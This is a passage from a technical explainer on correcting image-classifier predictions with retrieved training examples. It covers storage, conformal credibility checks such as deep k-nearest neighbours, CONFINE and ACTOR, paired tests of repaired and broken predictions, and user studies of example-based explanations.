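A trigger probably reduces this leak, because the base classifier tends to be confident about its own training images, so few of them would reach the neighbour search. But the base classifier may leak membership as well, since Shokri and colleagues' attack can use differences such as unusual confidence on training records. Storing embeddings instead of images prevents the system from displaying anyone's photograph, but a training image would still match its stored embedding at distance 0.

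### Deleting and relabelling examples

The store is easier to change than a network's weights because an operator can edit a single record. If the van video has the wrong label, correcting the label changes the next vote. If someone asks the operator to remove a photograph, deleting its record ends the photograph's influence on retrieval. Removing one image's influence from a trained network is much harder, and researchers are still developing methods for it.

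Geirhos and colleagues consider deletion from such a store complete only if the network that computes the embeddings was not trained on the deleted image. They suggest training the network on public data that nobody is likely to withdraw and keeping private images only in the store, perhaps on the user's own device.

Most of these correction methods do not meet this condition, because their embeddings come from a network trained on the stored images. Deleting a photograph stops the system from retrieving it, but the photograph may still affect the base classifier's answers and the embeddings of the remaining examples. Similarly, a wrong label may still affect them after it is corrected in the store. An operator who expects deletion requests should therefore use a separate public encoder for retrieval, and should not train the base classifier on images that people may withdraw.

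### Storage and search

An ImageNet store with one ResNet-50 embedding per training image contains 1.28 million lists of 2,048 numbers. At four bytes per number, this takes up

$$1{,}280{,}000\times 2{,}048\times 4\ \text{bytes}\approx 10.5\ \text{GB}.$$

ResNet-50 has about 25.6 million weights, or 0.1 GB, so the store is about a hundred times as large as the network. The labels add only a few megabytes. Storing the embeddings as two-byte numbers would halve the total, but might make the distances slightly less precise. A method that matches patches would need about 514 GB to store embeddings of the same length for all 49 patches of every image, unless it recomputed them from the retrieved images each time.

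Comparing one input with every stored example takes about 2.6 billion multiplications. ResNet-50 uses roughly 4 billion to classify an image, so a full search adds about two-thirds to the arithmetic. A graphics processor can do this quickly if the store fits in its memory, but a small camera probably could not hold the store.

A better embedding network can need fewer stored examples. Geirhos and colleagues compared three sizes of DINOv2. The largest (300 million weights) needed only about 70,000 stored images to match the accuracy of the smallest (21 million weights) with 1.28 million. With a single example per class, the largest still classified 59 per cent of ImageNet's validation images correctly. Those 1,000 examples would take up only 8 MB if each were stored as 2,048 four-byte numbers.

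At the other extreme, three billion embeddings of that length would take up almost 25 terabytes. For stores of this size, Geirhos and colleagues used ScaNN, a program that speeds up the search for neighbours. Faster searches are often approximate, and a missed neighbour can change a close vote. In Amazon's comparison, the approximate search recovered far fewer of the known catalogue entries.

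## How can a correction be tested before it replaces the original answer?

Before turning the method on, an operator can run it on labelled images and count how many wrong answers it corrects and how many correct answers it makes wrong. Once it is running, the system can check how well the stored examples support each new label before replacing the original answer.

### Credibility

Deep k-nearest neighbours, the 2018 method of Papernot and McDaniel, judges a label by the input's neighbours at every layer of the network. If Ω_λ(x) holds the k training images closest to x at layer λ, the number of neighbours with a label other than j, over all L layers, is

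$$\alpha(x,j)=\sum_{\lambda=1}^{L}\bigl|\{i\in\Omega_\lambda(x): y_i\neq j\}\bigr| .$$

This total is the label's *nonconformity*. It means little on its own, because an ordinary but difficult image can also have many neighbours that disagree. If A lists the same totals for held-out images and their true labels, the *p-value* of label j is the share of them that are at least as large:

$$p_j(x)=\frac{|\{\alpha\in A:\alpha\ge\alpha(x,j)\}|}{|A|}.$$

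The method predicts the label with the highest p-value, and that p-value is the prediction's credibility.

Suppose a small network has three layers and retrieves five neighbours of the blurred van at each. The first layer gives three cars, a truck and a bus; the second gives three cars and two trucks; and the last gives two cars and three trucks. There are 100 held-out images.

| Label | Neighbours with another label | Held-out images with at least as many | p-value |
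|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 7 | 12 | 0.12 |
| Truck | 9 | 5 | 0.05 |
| Bus | 14 | 0 | 0.00 |

The prediction is "car", although a vote at the last layer alone would have given "truck". The credibility of "car" is only 0.12, so its support is weak by the standard of ordinary images. Papernot and McDaniel also define "confidence" as one minus the second-highest p-value, a measure unrelated to class probabilities. Here it is 0.95, which means only that "truck" has even less support than "car".

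With 75 neighbours per layer, the method classified 99.1 per cent of MNIST digits correctly, compared with 99.2 per cent for the network alone. It scored 90.9 per cent against the network's 90.6 on photographed house numbers (the SVHN dataset), and 93.6 against 93.4 on traffic signs. Papernot and Frosst write in *How to know when machine learning does not know* that the two answers typically differ when the network's answer was wrong or uncertain. But the accuracies are almost identical, so the method's corrections and new errors nearly cancelled out. Its credibility score is more useful, and Papernot and Frosst suggest using it to reject doubtful inputs.

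### What the conformal guarantee covers

Comparing a new case with held-out cases in this way is called *conformal prediction*, and it comes with a guarantee. Suppose the new image comes from the same source as 99 held-out images, so that shuffling all 100 would make no difference. Statisticians call such data *exchangeable*. The nonconformity of the new image's true label is then equally likely to take any rank among the 100, and the chance that it is one of the five highest is 5 per cent. In general, the true label's p-value is at or below ε no more than a share ε of the time. (For this to hold exactly, the new image has to count as one of the cases in the comparison.)

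The guarantee therefore limits how often the true label looks implausible, but not how often a wrong label looks plausible, which matters most for an acceptance check. Credibility also isn't the probability that a label is right. Even on ordinary images, about one true label in ten has a p-value below 0.1. When Sitawarin and Wagner rejected everything below that level, their accuracy on clean digits fell by almost eight points.

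A correction can still use the guarantee by applying it to the existing answer. Suppose the system replaces the base classifier's label only if that label's p-value is at or below ε. It would then replace a correct label only when the true label's p-value is that low, which happens for at most a share ε of all images. With ε = 0.01, the system would replace at most 100 correct labels per 10,000 images on average. The van's label, "truck", has a p-value of 0.05, so the system would keep it.

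This approach is less reliable for foggy photographs because they do not come from the same source as the clear held-out ones. In the example, 5 per cent of the held-out images have nine or more neighbours that disagree with their true label. If 30 per cent of foggy images do, a rule with ε = 0.05 will treat the true label as implausible six times as often as intended.

When Papernot and McDaniel rotated every test image by 45 degrees, average credibility was 9 per cent on the MNIST digits and 18 per cent on the house numbers. On exchangeable images, it would average about 50 per cent or more. They count the low scores as a success because they wanted to recognise inputs unlike the training data. But a rotated 4 should still be classified as a 4, and a system that required at least 20 per cent credibility would probably reject most corrections to such images, including the right ones.

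The network's top class probability also fell on the rotated images, to averages of 31 and 33 per cent. Papernot and McDaniel conclude from credibility's lower averages that it is the better warning. The comparison is unfair because, on ordinary images, credibility spreads over the whole range while the top class probability is usually above 80 per cent. An AUROC for each would be more informative.

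One remedy is to use foggy images as the held-out set. The guarantee then applies to fog of that kind and thickness, but not to thicker fog or to rain.

### CONFINE

Searching every layer takes a lot of memory. *CONFINE* (Huang, Lala and Jha, 2024) reports that deep k-nearest neighbours ran out of memory on five of six datasets. On the sixth, readings from medical sensors, the method was 96.41 per cent accurate, compared with 98.07 per cent for the original network.

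Their own method, CONFINE, uses a single layer and replaces the count with a ratio of cosine distances:

$$A_k(x,j)=\frac{\text{mean distance to the }k\text{ nearest examples with label }j}{\text{mean distance to the }k\text{ nearest examples with any other label}} .$$

This ratio is close to the inverse of the trust score, but it uses k neighbours on each side instead of one. Unlike the trust score, CONFINE compares the ratio with those of held-out images and converts it to a p-value.

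Huang and colleagues give two examples from PathMNIST, a collection of small images of colon tissue. For a sample of fat tissue, the nearest examples of fat were about 0.03 away and all the others were more than 0.2 away. CONFINE labelled it correctly with a credibility of 0.773. For a sample of the tissue that surrounds tumours, the nearest examples of both kinds were about 0.12 to 0.17 away. CONFINE wrongly labelled it "debris" with a credibility of only 0.045, so a threshold of 0.05 would have prevented the mistake.

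CONFINE has no trigger and replaces every prediction. It raised accuracy from 93.92 to 94.37 per cent on CIFAR-10, from 90.65 to 94.22 on PathMNIST and from 91.78 to 94.78 on images from abdominal scans. However, Huang and colleagues tried 119 combinations of layer, k and temperature for these three datasets and chose the ones with the highest accuracy on the test images. Much of the gain on CIFAR-10, which is 45 images in 10,000, could come from that choice. The gain on PathMNIST, about 256 images in 7,180, is harder to explain that way. It is also interesting because the PathMNIST test images came from a different clinical centre than the training images.

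However, the guarantee did not hold after the change of centre. The true label's p-value should be above ε at least 1 − ε of the time, but Huang and colleagues found that it was above ε far less often on PathMNIST with embeddings from just before the output layer. The problem disappeared when they mixed the images from both centres and split them again at random, so the cause was the difference between the centres rather than the calculation. Using the class probabilities as the embedding mostly fixed the problem, but they needed the test labels to discover that.

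This was not a test of blur or noise. Still, if a change of clinic can invalidate the p-values, thick fog probably can too.

The guarantee also holds only on average across classes. On CIFAR-10, only four of the ten classes reached the required level. All ten reached it when each label was compared only with held-out images of its own class. This change lowered accuracy by 1.65 points on the abdominal scans and by less than 0.4 on the other datasets, probably because each comparison then uses fewer images.

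### The classifier's record on similar images

Olsson, Gillblad and colleagues describe a simpler check, without p-values, in *Explaining Probabilistic Fault Diagnosis and Classification using Case-based Reasoning*. They retrieve the past cases most similar to a new one, run the classifier on them and report the share it gets right, which they call the *local accuracy*. Their classifier sorted defects in steel plates into seven types and was right only a little over 70 per cent of the time. They report that local accuracy exposed cases where the classifier gave its answer a high probability but was unreliable on similar plates.

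A correction method could compare the base classifier's accuracy on similar labelled images with the correction's. Suppose that, among the 20 labelled images most similar to the van, the base classifier is right on 9 and the correction on 14. That favours the correction, though a difference of five in 20 may well be chance. The 20 images should not come from the training set, because a network gets nearly all of its training images right, so its accuracy on them would greatly overstate its accuracy on new images.

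### ACTOR

*Training-Free Active Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language Models* (Bang, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) presents ACTOR, a method that corrects CLIP's predictions and guards against bad corrections mainly through its acceptance check. CLIP classifies an image by comparing its embedding with embeddings of the class names.

ACTOR's store starts empty and fills with images from deployment, not training images. After the system gives its answer for an image, it may ask a person for the true label, for up to 10 per cent of all images. The labelled image then goes into the store, where it can help only with later images. Unlike clean training photographs, the stored examples therefore come from the same conditions as the images they correct, but someone has to pay for their labels.

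The trigger flags predictions with an entropy of at least 0.2, which is a low threshold. If the logarithm is natural, a prediction with 95 per cent on one class and 5 per cent on another has an entropy of 0.199, just below the threshold.

For a flagged image x, ACTOR retrieves the two nearest labelled images, x₁ and x₂, and computes two measures. *Consistency* is 1 if they have the same label and 0 if they do not. *Reliability* is their average cosine similarity to the input:

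$$\text{Rel}=\tfrac12\bigl[\cos(\phi(x),\phi(x_1))+\cos(\phi(x),\phi(x_2))\bigr].$$

The system adopts the neighbours' label if consistency times reliability exceeds 0.85. If the two images nearest to the van both show cars, with similarities of 0.91 and 0.83, the average is 0.87 and the label becomes "car". With similarities of 0.91 and 0.77, the average is 0.84, so the system keeps its answer and asks a person for the label. If one of the two images shows a truck instead, the product can't exceed 0.85, however similar the images are to the van.

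When the strict rule fails after ACTOR has used up its labelling budget, it takes the label of the single nearest image, provided that label is among CLIP's five most probable classes. This fallback is much looser, since the nearest image can be far away and the second-nearest can have a different label. The top-five check gives less protection when there are fewer classes. It allows only 0.5% of the possible labels when there are 1,000 classes, but half of them when there are ten.

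The next table gives results with the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP. TDA is an existing method that uses a memory of CLIP's earlier predictions to improve its answers.

| Test set | CLIP | CLIP with ACTOR | TDA | TDA with ACTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 63.52% | 65.90% | 70.08% | 70.88% |
| ImageNet-A | 54.65% | 55.85% | 60.13% | 60.73% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 59.80% | 59.69% | 64.41% | 64.54% |
| ImageNet-R | 75.36% | 76.33% | 80.52% | 80.83% |
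| ImageNet-Sketch | 44.05% | 50.29% | 50.96% | 55.01% |

Accuracy rose by more than two and a half points only on the sketches. On ImageNet-V2, it fell in six of the ten combinations of network and base method that Bang and colleagues tested, although they describe the improvements as consistent. Most of the falls were a few tenths of a point or less. The largest, from 63.20 to 61.94 per cent, varied a lot between runs.

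The size of the store may explain part of this. ImageNet-V2 has 10,000 images in 1,000 classes, so labelling 10 per cent of the images gives about one label per class, and the store will seldom hold two neighbours from the same class. The same percentage gives about five labels per class for ImageNet-Sketch. It gives about 81 for EuroSAT, which has ten classes of satellite images, and there CLIP's accuracy rose from 44.25 to 80.63 per cent.

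Any method with that many true labels should improve, so Bang and colleagues gave the same labels to two methods that use them to tune the text that CLIP compares with each image. Across 15 datasets, CLIP alone averaged 61.12 per cent, the two tuned versions averaged 65.15 and 65.20, and ACTOR averaged 67.65.

In their most useful experiment for judging acceptance checks, they kept the stored images fixed and changed only the rule for using them. The last column shows the share of applied corrections that turned a right answer into a wrong one, averaged over five datasets.

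| Rule | Accuracy | Corrections that broke a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| TDA, no correction | 65.31% | – |
| Copy the nearest label | 67.00% | 14.98% |
| Majority of five neighbours | 67.22% | 13.68% |
| Similarity above threshold only | 67.30% | 13.56% |
| Two neighbours agree only | 68.78% | 11.99% |
| Both conditions | 69.50% | 5.28% |

Each condition alone did little to reduce the harm, but together they cut it by more than half. The true rate of harm may be higher than these shares. ACTOR's algorithm also "applies" the neighbours' label when it matches the existing answer, and if those cases were counted, they lowered the shares.

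Requiring a third neighbour to agree made the corrections even more accurate but lowered overall accuracy, because fewer images qualified for correction.

None of the 15 datasets has artificial blur or noise. The method also assumes that the people who supply the labels make no mistakes.

### Counting repaired and broken predictions

The operator needs a set of labelled images to test whether the whole method is worth using, because checks on single images cannot show this. These images must not have been used to train the network, fill the store or choose thresholds. The operator runs the classifier on them with and without the correction, then counts how many wrong predictions the correction fixed and how many right ones it made wrong, for each class and each distortion.

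The breakdown matters because a good total can hide a loss. In the invented example with 10,000 distorted images, the correction repaired 400 predictions and broke 150. Suppose there were 2,500 images of each of four distortions:

| Distortion (invented) | Repaired | Broken | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 190 | 20 | +6.8 points |
| Blur | 120 | 25 | +3.8 points |
| Noise | 60 | 45 | +0.6 points |
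| Brightness | 30 | 60 | −1.2 points |

This operator might switch the correction off for overexposed images, then check that decision on new images. The operator needs to do the same for individual classes, because the average gain would do little to justify the correction if most of the 150 broken predictions were stop signs.

Ishimoto and colleagues studied Arachne, which edits a network's weights, and found that the right answers it broke tended to have high entropy, while the errors it failed to repair tended to be confident ones. If corrections from stored examples follow the same pattern, an entropy trigger selects the right answers that are easiest to break.

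Ishimoto and colleagues predicted which correct answers Arachne would break with an average AUROC of 0.931, but their average for predicting which errors it would repair was only 0.768. Two of their four measures require the true label, so this kind of prediction is useful for analysing a labelled test set but not for deciding about a new image.

### A paired test

The next step is to work out whether a gain could be luck. The two sets of answers concern the same images, so the test should compare them image by image. Score each image +1 if the correction repairs it, −1 if it breaks it and 0 otherwise. The average score is the change in accuracy, and its standard error is

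$$SE=\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{R+B-\frac{(R-B)^2}{N}} .$$

With N = 10,000, R = 400 and B = 150, the square root is √(550 − 6.25) ≈ 23.3, so the standard error is about 0.23 percentage points. The 95 per cent interval for the 2.5-point gain is about 2.0 to 3.0 points.

*McNemar's test* uses the same counts differently. If the correction made no difference on average, each of the 550 changes between right and wrong would be equally likely to be a repair or a breakage. We would then expect about 275 repairs, with a standard deviation of about 12. The actual 400 is more than ten standard deviations above that, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

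Treating the two accuracies as if they came from different images would lose much of the information gained by testing both on the same images. If the classifier was right on 79 per cent of the images before correction and 81.5 per cent after, the standard error of the difference would then be about 0.56 points, more than twice what it is when the answers are compared image by image.

A small test set gives weaker evidence. With 400 images and the same rates, the correction would repair 16 answers and break 6. The gain is still 2.5 percentage points, but if repairs and breakages were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 5 per cent of the time.

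The same arithmetic casts doubt on Schneider's result for ResNet-34 on ImageNet, where averaging with the neighbours changed roughly 550 predictions for a net gain of about 27. If every change either corrected a wrong label or replaced a correct one, the standard error would be about 23 images, and the gain could easily be due to chance. The gain would be significant at the usual 5 per cent level only if almost two-thirds of the changes replaced one wrong label with another.

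The formula assumes that the images are independent, but distorted copies of one photograph are not. Suppose the 10,000 images are 2,000 photographs, each shown at five levels of fog. If the correction always treats the five copies alike, the test effectively has only 80 repairs and 30 breakages among 2,000 cases, and the standard error rises to 0.52 points. Adding up the scores for each photograph and calculating the standard error from those totals solves the problem. Neighbouring video frames need similar treatment.

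Testing many groups also risks mistaking chance differences for real effects. Fifteen distortions and ten classes give 150 combinations, and at the 5 per cent level seven or eight would appear to show an effect even if the correction did nothing. A surprising result for one combination therefore needs confirmation on new images.

### Thresholds on new distortions

A threshold that works for one distortion can fail on another because distortions change the similarity scores. Suppose an operator sets ACTOR's similarity threshold using blurred images, where pairs of neighbours from the right class have an average similarity of 0.90 and pairs from a wrong class average 0.80. A threshold of 0.85 separates them well. Noise might lower the two averages to 0.82 and 0.72, and then hardly any correction would pass, so nearly all the original answers would stand. Fog makes photographs greyer and more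 alike, so it might raise the averages to 0.95 and 0.88, and most of the wrong pairs would pass too.

The operator should therefore tune the thresholds on some distortions and count repairs and breakages on others. With four distortions, the operator can run four rounds, each time tuning on three and testing on the fourth. The test photographs should also differ from the tuning photographs, and the operator should give the result for the worst distortion as much attention as the average. If the operator adjusts the thresholds after seeing these results, the test has to start again with new distortions.

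Bang and colleagues avoided tuning on their test sets by fixing the thresholds before they saw any results, but those values may not suit every model or dataset. With SigLIP, ACTOR raised accuracy on EuroSAT by only 0.42 points, from 33.88 to 34.30 per cent, compared with 36 points with CLIP. If they used the same thresholds for both models, the smaller gain may be because SigLIP's similarities or probabilities are on a different scale, though they did not test this.

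No set of test distortions will match deployment exactly, so the correction is also worth testing on real images. The system can record the corrections it would have made while still returning the base classifier's answers. People then need to label only the images where the two answers differ, because the correction doesn't affect accuracy on the rest. Suppose the correction would change 700 of 10,000 answers. Of these, 400 would go from wrong to right, 150 from right to wrong, and 150 from one wrong label to another. Labelling a random 200 of the 700 would estimate the net gain of 250 correct answers with a standard error of about 34.

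## Do the retrieved examples help people catch wrong answers?

The people who check disputed answers could also look at the training images behind each correction, if privacy allows. Whether this helps depends on which images they see. In two studies with bird photographs, people who saw similar images of only the predicted species accepted most of the wrong labels. They caught more errors when they saw images of several likely species, or when the matching parts were marked, but they also rejected more correct labels. These studies are only indirect evidence about corrections, because people judged a single label rather than choosing between an original label and its correction.

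### Examples of one species or five

Nguyen and colleagues tested the examples from PCNN, which re-ranks a classifier's most probable classes by comparing the input with a training image of each. They recruited 60 people from their own institution who were not bird experts. Each person saw 30 photographs, one at a time, with PCNN's final label and five training images, and answered yes or no to whether the label was right. For 33 people, all five images showed the predicted species. The other 27 saw one image from each of the five most probable species. (An appendix gives the group sizes as 35 and 25, but the published numbers of answers, 990 and 810, fit 33 and 27.)

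The photographs came from a pool of 600, of which PCNN had labelled 300 correctly and 300 wrongly, so guessing would be right about half the time.

| Training images shown | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted species only | 90.99% | 22.28% | 54.55% |
| Five likely species | 79.78% | 49.31% | 64.58% |

The first group did little better than chance. Of its 990 labels, 525 happened to be wrong, so a person who rejected everything would have scored 53 per cent. This imbalance also exaggerates the difference between the groups. With equal numbers of right and wrong labels, the groups would have scored 56.6 and 64.5 per cent, a gain of about eight points instead of ten. The difference is still unlikely to be due to chance, because its standard error is only about 2.3 points if the published standard deviations describe variation between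 participants.

Part of the gain could come from greater suspicion. Subtracting the share of wrong labels a group accepted from the share of right labels it accepted is one way to separate suspicion from skill, because people who accept labels at random score zero however trusting they are. The first group accepted 91.0% of right labels and 77.7% of wrong ones, a difference of 13.3 points. The second accepted 79.8% and 50.7%, a difference of 29.1 points. The second group was more suspicious, but it was also better at telling right labels from wrong ones.

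Suspicion becomes expensive when most labels are right. PCNN was right on 88.59 per cent of the full test set. If people kept the same habits there, those who saw five species would make the right decision 76.3 per cent of the time and those who saw one species 83.2 per cent. Accepting every label without looking would score 88.6 per cent. Checking with five species does better than blind acceptance only when

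$$0.493\,w>0.202\,(1-w),$$

where w is the share of wrong labels, so w has to exceed about 29 per cent. People might become more trusting if they knew that most labels were right, so this is a rough figure. Still, it suggests asking them to check only the predictions that a trigger flags.

The study had no group without examples, so it cannot show whether images of the predicted species hurt people's judgments or just didn't help. Seeing the classifier's confidence may also have affected people's answers. Nguyen and colleagues write that they hid the class scores to limit bias, but their sample screens show the confidence in the predicted label, such as 17 per cent for a Brewer Blackbird.

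### Marking the parts that match

The 2022 study by Nguyen and colleagues did include people who saw no retrieved examples. It tested EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr, which classify images by matching patches, alongside a plain nearest-neighbour vote and an ordinary ResNet-50. The researchers recruited about 60 people online for each combination of explanation type and image set (ImageNet or birds). Only those who passed a short test without a mistake went on to judge whether 30 labels were right, drawn from a pool with equal numbers of right and wrong labels.

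All participants saw the predicted label and the classifier's confidence. Before each judgement, they also saw photographs of the predicted class, three for ImageNet and six for birds. The ResNet-50 group saw only this, while the other groups also saw up to five retrieved images of the predicted class. Two of those groups also saw boxes around the matching patches.

| What people saw | ImageNet: accuracy | Right accepted | Wrong rejected | Birds: accuracy | Right accepted | Wrong rejected |
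|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieved images (ResNet-50) | 81.6% | 92% | 71% | 65.5% | 90% | 41% |
| Neighbours from a plain vote | 75.8% | 95% | 56% | 64.8% | 96% | 33% |
| EMD-Corr, no boxes | 77.7% | 95% | 60% | 64.1% | 93% | 35% |
| EMD-Corr, with boxes | 78.9% | 94% | 64% | 67.6% | 85% | 50% |
| CHM-Corr, no boxes | 77.6% | 97% | 59% | 65.7% | 93% | 39% |
| CHM-Corr, with boxes | 77.2% | 95% | 60% | 69.7% | 86% | 53% |

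Some of the separate figures for right and wrong bird labels come from the paper. The others are calculated from each group's accuracy and acceptance rate, assuming the group judged equal numbers of right and wrong labels.

On ImageNet, the people who saw no retrieved images did best, mainly because they rejected more wrong labels. People may not need similar images to recognise familiar objects such as teapots. But the four classifiers made different mistakes on different photographs, so the retrieved images may not explain the whole difference. Nguyen and colleagues note that an earlier study, which used the same classifier throughout, found that neighbours helped.

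Comparing the same method with and without boxes is fairer, because the classifier and its retrieved images stay the same. On birds, the boxes raised people's accuracy by 3.5 points for EMD-Corr and 4.0 for CHM-Corr, and both differences were statistically significant. On ImageNet, the differences were small and not significant. The boxes made people reject more bird labels, both correct and wrong. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that people doubted a label when a box marked an uninformative piece of background. If so, the boxes helped partly by exposing poor matches.

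The researchers also calculated the result of keeping the classifier's confident answers and asking people about the rest, much as a trigger would. On ImageNet, this combination beat the classifier alone by 1.3 to 2.5 points. On bird images, the change ranged from a loss of 0.7 points with the plain vote to a gain of 0.8 with CHM-Corr. The calculation presumably counts a person as right for rejecting a wrong label, even though someone still has to find the correct one.

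Neither study used blurred or foggy photographs. Fog makes it harder for a person to compare the input with a clear training image, so their results may be too optimistic for distorted images.

### Why a wrong answer can look right

If a classifier mistakes an Elegant Tern for a Caspian Tern, a display limited to the predicted class shows the five Caspian Tern photographs that look most like the input. They will probably look very similar to it, because the two species are alike and the system picks the five from the roughly 30 photographs that the bird training set has of each species. The viewer cannot see that some Elegant Tern photographs look even more similar.

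In one published example, the plain vote and CHM-Corr gave a bird the same wrong label. All four people who saw the plain vote's neighbours accepted the label, while all three who saw CHM-Corr's marked images rejected it. The plain vote's neighbours were less varied by two measures of image similarity, so people had fewer differences to notice.

People in the plain-vote group accepted about 67 per cent of the wrong bird labels. The PCNN paper's figure of 81.5 per cent, from the same study, is the acceptance rate for all labels, right and wrong.

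*Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) describes a method that replaces the nearest examples with ones that better represent their class. With these examples, participants rated the classifier's wrong answers as less correct on average (2.49 instead of 2.83), while their ratings of right answers hardly changed (4.33 and 4.35). They also decided about three seconds faster. Their trust in the system and satisfaction with it did not differ significantly.

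The natural way to display a correction would be to show the closest training images for both the old label and the new one. A person checking the blurred van would see the most similar trucks beside the most similar cars. The PCNN result makes this look promising, but a study would have to test it on actual corrections, including incorrect ones.

### Similar examples and influential examples

A retrieved image is *similar* to the input because its embedding is close. That does not make it *influential*, which means that it changed what the network learned. To measure influence, a researcher could remove training example i, train the network again and see how much the prediction changes. If θ stands for the original weights, θ₋ᵢ for the weights learned without example i, and ŷ for the predicted class, the influence on input x is

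$$I_i(x)=p_{\theta}(\hat y\mid x)-p_{\theta_{-i}}(\hat y\mid x).$$

Suppose the training set contains 200 nearly identical video frames of a delivery van. A search for examples similar to a new photograph of the van will return several of them, but removing any one would hardly change the network, because the other 199 provide the same information. Conversely, a photograph of a pickup labelled "car" might have shifted the boundary between cars and trucks, so it could affect the answer for the van without being among its nearest neighbours.

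Measuring the influence of every training image in CIFAR-10 exactly would take 50,000 training runs, and random differences between runs could hide the small effect of one image. A neighbour search takes much less compute, but it measures similarity rather than influence.

The neighbours also depend on which layer of the network is searched. Dong, Boström and colleagues (2025), in *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks*, took neighbour votes at each of 20 layers of a ResNet-18. For a blue car on a white background, the early layers retrieved images with similar colours and textures, the middle layers retrieved cars with a similar front, and the deepest layers retrieved vehicles that sometimes looked quite different. The network therefore has no single set of "most similar" training images that could explain its answer.

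Dong and colleagues describe the retrieved images as influencing the prediction. The images do influence the neighbour vote, which uses their labels directly. But the experiments do not show that the images influenced what the network learned, because the researchers did not retrain it without them.

### Which answer does a retrieved image explain?

Keane and Kenny (2019), in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, draw on an older distinction between explaining how a system reached an answer and explaining why the answer is good. They call the first *transparency* and the second *justification*. They also distinguish systems that use similar cases to explain a network's prediction from systems that use the cases to make the prediction.

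The base classifier labels the van "truck" before the system searches the store, so the retrieved images play no part in that answer. If a vote then changes the label to "car", the neighbours' labels help determine the new answer. InputReflector takes the new label from a single retrieved image. PCNN uses the retrieved images together with the comparator's scores and the classifier's probabilities, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their method shows how the labels were re-ranked but not how the classifier first predicted them.

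Testing an image's effect on the correction requires no retraining. Suppose the van's five neighbours are three cars and two trucks, and the sixth-closest image is a truck. Deleting one of the cars from the store brings in the sixth image and changes the vote from 3–2 for "car" to 3–2 for "truck", so the correction depended on that car. The test does not show why the network put these images close together or how the deleted image affected the original prediction.

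Neighbours can still help diagnose a mistake in the first answer. Bilgin and Gunestas (2021), in *Explaining Inaccurate Predictions of Models through k-Nearest Neighbors*, ran the training examples closest to a misclassified input through the same network. In one test, a small network that identified irises from four measurements misclassified two of 50 test flowers. For the one they examined in detail, most of the 11 nearest training flowers belonged to another species, and the network classified them correctly. This suggested that the misclassified flower lay near the boundary between two species, as did plots of the measurements. Bilgin and Gunestas also suggest that such a neighbour may have disrupted the network's answer, but they did not test this by retraining.

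### The same explanation for different answers

Even an example that contributed to an answer may not be enough to explain it. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) shows this for networks that classify images by comparing them with learned *prototypes*, which represent parts of training images, such as a beak or a patch of colour. The network scores how strongly each prototype appears in the input, then combines the scores to choose a class. The usual explanation shows only the prototypes with the highest scores.

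Their constructed example has two kinds of penguin and five prototypes:

| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Score in image A | Score in image B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal crest | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

Multiplying the scores by the weights gives image A 47 points for "emperor" and 115 for "royal". Image B gets 137 for "emperor" and 115 for "royal". The royal beak has the highest score in both images, so an explanation that shows only the top prototype is the same for both, although the network labels them differently.

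Soria and colleagues instead look for an explanation that guarantees the label. One of their methods reveals the scores from highest to lowest and allows each hidden score to be anywhere between zero and the lowest score revealed. It stops when no combination of hidden scores could change the label. For image A, the royal beak alone is not enough to guarantee the label. Once the neck patch's score of 3 is revealed, no hidden score can exceed 3, and the worst case for "royal" is 95 points against 81 for "emperor". These two prototypes therefore guarantee the label.

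With this method, trained networks needed an average of 41 prototypes on CIFAR-10 and 239 on the bird photographs, far more than the usual ten. Wrong predictions needed more than right ones. Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all explanations with ten prototypes are misleading for the networks they tested. The averages alone do not establish that nearly all are misleading. Correct predictions on car models needed only 12.3 prototypes on average, so ten may have been enough for many of them.

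A plain neighbour vote is easier to explain completely. If three of the five neighbours are cars, those three labels guarantee that "car" wins. In the 2022 user study, however, 20 neighbours voted and people saw at most five, all from the winning class. Five votes out of 20 do not guarantee a win, and people could not see any votes for other classes. When a method averages the vote with the network's probabilities, even all the neighbours' labels do not fully explain the answer, because two images with the same neighbours can get different answers if the network's probabilities for them differ.
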